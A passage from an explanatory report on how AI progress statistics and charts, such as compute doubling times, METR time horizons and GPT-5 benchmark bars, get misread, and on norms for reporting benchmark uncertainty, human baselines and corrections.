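Other publications kept using the faster rate. *How to manage AI's energy demand*, published by the World Economic Forum in April 2024, said that the computing power needed to sustain AI's rise was doubling roughly every 100 days. That is 3.3 months, so it looks like OpenAI's figure after rounding. At that rate, the largest training run of April 2024 would have used more than ten million times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did in October 2017. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute suggest that the real increase was around a hundredfold.

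The World Economic Forum's version also changed what the number measured. OpenAI had counted the operations in individual training runs. The Forum's article was about energy demand, which depends on the total amount of computing, including that used to run models for customers, and on the energy used per operation, which falls as chips improve. Even a correct doubling time for the largest training runs would not have shown how fast energy demand was growing.

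Short doubling times may keep being cited because they are easy to repeat without their dates. "Compute in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2017" clearly describes a past period, but when shortened to "compute doubles every 3.4 months", it sounds like a general law.

### What experiments show about reading charts

In *How Deceptive Are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2015), Pandey, Rall and colleagues tested how much a chart's design alone can mislead. They showed each online participant either a distorted chart or a fair one of the same data. The distortions were a cut-off axis, circles whose areas exaggerated a difference, a stretched line chart and an upside-down vertical axis. For the first three, participants rated the size of a difference or change on a five-point scale, and those who saw distorted charts tended to give more extreme ratings. The upside-down axis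 led most people who saw it to misread the direction of change.

Among AI charts, the closest match is OpenAI's GPT-5 coding chart, whose bars exaggerated the lead over o3 as a cut-off axis does. The distorted charts in the experiment also had accurate labels, which suggests that printing the right numbers on such a chart doesn't fully protect readers. But the experiment used simple charts of unfamiliar data and questioned participants straight away, so it can't show how long a false impression lasts or whether experts who know the benchmarks would form one.

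In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 people in the United States a graph of coronavirus deaths, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis chosen at random. When asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more, 84% of those with the linear graph answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The groups also made different predictions and had different views on policy. The effect on policy views may not generalize, since Sevi and colleagues found in a Canadian experiment the same year that the scale made no difference to support for confinement.

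METR's best-known chart has a logarithmic axis, so many readers probably underestimate its recent increases in hours. The linear version isn't better for every purpose, though. Romano and colleagues asked about absolute increases in deaths, which a linear axis shows directly. The logarithmic graph might well have done better if they had asked whether deaths were growing at a faster or slower rate, and debates about AI are often about the rate.

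Neither experiment covers most of the errors in this section. Someone can read every value on METR's chart correctly and still think that the hours apply to all jobs, because the mistake comes from the words around the chart. A better test would show officials the same time-horizon chart with different captions, then ask which tasks they would let an AI system do without supervision. Including or omitting the success rate, the word "software" and the interval separately would show which caveat most affects their answers.

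### Where the corrections went

The table follows six widely shared charts and figures from their origin to later uses. These uses are individual examples, so they show how a correction can get lost but not how often that happens.

| Chart or figure | Main flaw | Correction | Did later users adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (OpenAI, 2018) | Readers took a 2012–2017 trend for a lasting one | Six-month doubling time since 2010 (Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) | Partly: the 2025 Safety Report did, the World Economic Forum did not |
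| AI against human scores (Kiela and colleagues, 2021) | Readers took test scores for general abilities | Newer tests added in 2023, with the old warning repeated | Hardly: Our World in Data replaced test names with names of abilities |
| "Half of AI researchers" (AI Impacts, 2022) | Speakers left out disempowerment and the exact question | Larger survey in 2023, with shares of 38% to 51% depending on the wording | Partly: some reports still confused the median, the mean and "at least" |
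| Time horizons (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) | Readers dropped the success rate and the limit to software | New title, answers to common questions, corrected values | Partly: Cotra used the new value, Thompson the old one |
| AI 2027 graph (2025) | The curve did not come from the forecasting model | Fixed data points, then a revised model | Partly: Naam compared both the original scenario and newer projections with company data |
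| GPT-5 launch charts (OpenAI, 2025) | Bars did not match their numbers | Correct charts within hours | Mostly, though the faulty video stayed online |

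## Norms for honest numbers and how far they are followed

Companies can report their models' test scores largely as they like, and only some developers routinely include error bars. Since 2024, researchers and government institutes have published detailed but voluntary recommendations for reporting scores. Binding rules apply mainly to the most powerful models. They cover how developers test those models and what they disclose about safety, but not the format of charts published at a model's launch.

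### The uncertainty in one score

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model solved. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger set of similar ones, another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the one that the whole set would give:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. GPT-5's launch score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.9%. On all 500 tasks, the standard error would be √(0.749 × 0.251 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 3.8 points, so it runs from 71.1% to 78.7%. On the 477 tasks that OpenAI actually used, the margin is 3.9 points.

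The formula is standard statistics, but Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that AI developers mostly ignored it. They usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended reporting the number of questions and putting the standard error in brackets under each score.

The interval describes how well a model would do on other tasks of the same kind, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these exact tasks, so the only uncertainty comes from the model's own variation from run to run. According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ clearly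 on the benchmark even if the evidence can't show which would do better on similar tasks. NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating.

The interval for generalized accuracy is often too narrow because the formula treats every task as independent. Reading tests such as DROP ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

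SWE-bench Verified has a milder version of this problem, since its 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analysed 129 public submissions to the benchmark. For a typical submission, differences between projects accounted for about 3.4% of the variation in results. That sounds negligible, but it adds up when each project supplies many tasks. The textbook correction multiplies the standard error by

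√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of tasks per project and ρ is the share of variation between projects. If the 12 projects were equally large, m would be about 42 and the correction about 1.5, so GPT-5's margin would grow from 3.8 points to 5.9. They are not equally large, which would widen it further. The corrected margin is the right one for a claim about software projects in general.

Qiu also tested the effect of running only 40 tasks to save money. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score 95% of the time when the 40 tasks were chosen at random, but 83% of the time when they all came from one project. Estimating ρ from ten earlier submissions and widening the intervals accordingly raised the 83% to about 95%.

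The formula is also unreliable on small benchmarks. If a model solves all 30 tasks on a test, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error. Yet a model that solves 90% of such tasks on average would get a perfect score about 4% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

No version of the calculation accounts for wrong answer keys, leaked solutions or an unusually helpful prompt. Adding more tasks with the same fault narrows the interval without correcting the error in the estimate.

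### Comparing two models

Overlapping error bars don't show that two models are tied. GPT-5 and o3 attempted the same 477 tasks and scored 74.9% and 69.1%. Their separate intervals, 71.0% to 78.8% and 65.0% to 73.2%, overlap. But models tend to find the same tasks hard, so an unusually difficult selection lowers both scores and partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models task by task. The standard error of the difference is

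√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. If r were zero, the interval for GPT-5's lead would run from 0.1 to 11.5 points. If r were 0.5, a value Miller uses in an example, it would run from 1.8 to 9.8. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that GPT-5 solved about 63 tasks that o3 failed, and o3 solved about 35 that GPT-5 failed. Finding the true value requires task-by-task results for both models.

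An evaluator can also calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. In Miller's example, a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed, so on the same assumptions, detecting GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 would take about 54,500 questions.

Running each task several times reduces the uncertainty that comes from the model's inconsistency. In another of Miller's examples, four runs per question halve the variance, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

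### How often developers follow this advice

The closest evidence on error bars in developers' own reports is from spring 2025. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies had used a version of the same virology test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but Google left out the human experts' scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included.

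Three reports are too few to establish a rate, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for 2026. Studies of other groups suggest that leaving out uncertainty is common throughout AI research. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 16% of the benchmarks it reviewed used any statistical testing. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports that 21 of 28 results in studies of AI hiring tools were single numbers without any measure of variability.

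Much more data exists on whether evaluators disclose the settings a reader needs to repeat a test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, benchmark and type of score. At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of the groups. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 93.9%.

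For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. These figures may understate what companies disclose, because the database may not include settings that a developer mentions only in the text of a long report. For example, OpenAI described its 477 tasks and its extra prompt for GPT-5 in notes and a separate post.

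EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a later version of the project's website, gives the share with a missing setting as 78%. Evaluators may have become more open, but the database had also more than doubled, so the new entries may have come from better-documented sources.

### Describing the people in a comparison

When a chart compares AI with people, readers need to know who the people were. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, recommends that researchers define the group and its expertise, give people the same tools and time as the AI, keep repeated measurements, and record whom they excluded. Wei and colleagues published a reporting checklist for human baselines in 2025. They also found that company reports often claim a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were.

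*HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Forty-nine had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. Only one stated how long people had to answer, and only one gave the screen resolution. A person with a small screen or too little time may miss a detail that a model can detect, which would make the human baseline too low. Some of these benchmarks are older than the checklist, so the audit is better evidence of existing habits than of how researchers have responded to the checklist.

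Adding a human baseline can change the message of a chart. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with experts' scores and found that Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. But their virology comparison was uneven, as they disclosed, because the experts had to identify every correct answer to each question, while Gemini had to choose only one. The experts would probably have scored higher on Gemini's version.

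### Reporting tests for dangerous abilities

Reports on dangerous abilities need extra care because companies use them to argue that a model is safe to release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a developer should explain what threat a test concerns and what score would cause alarm, then give the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version and any safeguards that were active. It should report results with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and a comparison with humans or another baseline. It should also say what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

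STREAM assesses the reporting, not the test itself, so a company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test. Reporting can still reveal design problems. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, apparently showing no progress. OpenAI had used the version that requires choosing a single correct answer. On the harder version, which requires choosing all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The test's creators published their recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report, so the company couldn't have followed it. But a note that the easier version might no longer distinguish between strong models would have warned readers.

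Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the three spring 2025 reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. The companies did well on different criteria, and 16 of the 23 were at least partly met by one or more reports. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong.

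The reports came out before the standard, so these scores don't measure compliance with it. They also don't represent the whole industry, since Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open. A fair test of STREAM's influence would apply the same criteria to reports from 2026.

### Official guidance and whom it binds

NIST released a draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide's practices as voluntary and meant for developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Its reporting practices are to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify any claims. It suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and describes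 releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supported this structure but argued that the draft treated repeated runs too much like an optional extra. A single run can't show whether an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always fails on the same 30% of tasks, which its user can learn to avoid, or fails unpredictably on different tasks each time, which is much harder to manage. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models with five runs per task and found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy had risen steadily. They called their findings preliminary because they had used few benchmarks.

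Government AI institutes in several countries have also issued joint advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), tells evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error, and to state what decisions an evaluation should inform. A July 2026 guide from the institutes' international network, NAAIMES (2026), covers how to run automated tests but not how to interpret the results. This is a significant gap because the most common mistakes people make with METR's time-horizon chart are in interpreting it.

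The European Union comes closest to making such testing compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out ways to meet these requirements, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way.

| Source of the norm | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
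|---|---|---|
| Miller | Standard errors, task-by-task comparisons, enough questions | Nobody |
| Wei and colleagues' checklist | Details of the people in a human baseline | Nobody |
| McCaslin and colleagues | 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests | Nobody |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Uncertainty, shared data, qualified claims | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk testing and documentation | Companies that sign it |
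| EU AI Act | Model evaluation and reports of serious incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety practices and incident reports | Developers of models above its compute threshold |

The most specific advice about error bars and human baselines is therefore voluntary. This has some advantages, since statistical advice is still changing and a law that required Miller's basic formula would impose a method that is wrong for small benchmarks. A regulator could instead require companies to publish the number of tasks, the settings and the result for each task, and let readers choose the statistical method.

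### Correcting numbers in public

A good correction lets readers see what changed, when and why. METR publishes a dated change log beside a list of limitations, whereas OpenAI fixed its GPT-5 charts without a correction note.

Our World in Data keeps archived copies of its charts and a detailed record of the data behind them. The record for its chart *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) gives the creation date, the latest update, the dataset version, the original source and the day staff accessed it. It also includes two checksums, short codes calculated from the data and from their description, which change if the data or description changes. A reader with an archived copy can compare the codes to see whether the numbers have changed since.

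A chart can be well documented and still out of date. This chart's record lists an update period of 365 days and an update in August 2026, but the dataset version is still from April 2024. Contextual AI holds the copyright to the data, and the record marks them as not redistributable, which is an obstacle for anyone who wants to publish a corrected chart.

A change of method may also change the scores of old models. Epoch AI reported on 4 November 2026 that it had switched its capabilities index to a Bayesian statistical model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Its list of publications also shows when it last updated older pages. Anyone who quotes the index should give the date with the score, since values from before and after a change of method may not belong on the same line of a chart.

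Costa compared the results for seven models that METR had measured on both versions of its task set. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A chart that joined old values for early models to new values for later ones would therefore give a misleading growth rate. The safe procedure is to test the same models, chosen from across the whole range of scores, on both versions before joining the results. Costa estimated that detecting a 10% change in the scale would take about 31 models.

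Open data also let outsiders find problems that the original team didn't look for. Qiu could study the effect of SWE-bench's 12 projects because the benchmark's public archive lists which tasks each submission solved. Evaluation Cards invites readers to report wrong numbers with a source, and EvalEval Coalition, the group behind it, keeps a versioned history of corrections. Payment can attract more scrutiny, as with the $500 bounty for errors in the AI 2027 forecast, but outsiders still need access to the code and data.

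### Objections to the norms

Critics of these norms can point out that people who copy a chart rarely include its caveats. Reuel and colleagues tried to solve this by giving each benchmark a short, plain-language summary with fixed fields for what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use. For example, a policy official sees "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" instead of the list of missing settings shown to a researcher. People they interviewed liked the format, and one said it saved a great deal of time. But Reuel and colleagues had not yet tested systematically whether it helps readers, and a screenshot can omit the summary as easily as it can omit METR's answers to common misreadings.

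Another worry is that people will use uncertainty to dismiss real trends. Someone could cite the overlapping intervals for GPT-5 and o3 to deny that GPT-5 was better, although a task-by-task comparison probably favours GPT-5. But leaving out the intervals would also hide evidence for real differences. Even at the slow end of METR's original interval for the doubling time, 249 days, time horizons grow about 2.8-fold a year. The speed of the trend is therefore uncertain, but the interval gives no reason to doubt that the measured horizons rose.

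A finding of "no significant difference" needs the same care, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. With six or seven models in common, Costa needed a change of around 25% in a benchmark's scale to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Evaluators can prevent misuse of such findings by stating the smallest difference their test could reliably detect.

Private data are a harder problem. Costa examined the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no public estimate of training compute, including all those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both, too few to establish how compute relates to the length of tasks a model can do. METR had also produced 73% of the substantive measurements in the record, so an error in its method could affect most of them. Costa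 doesn't blame METR for this, and credits its documentation with making the audit possible.

Independent checks are rare for benchmark scores too. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. They could compare scores from different organisations in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold does not depend on the benchmark's size. On a test with 100 questions, two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much.

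McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are dangerous to publish, a company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report. Reed and colleagues propose the same for commercially valuable details. Someone outside the company can then check the work, but readers still have to trust the checker, as they did with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

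Companies could let outsiders check more of their results without revealing the tests by publishing which numbered tasks each model solved. Outsiders could then calculate paired comparisons and, if the company also showed which tasks shared a source, the effect of related tasks. They would still have to trust the company to include every task it had run.
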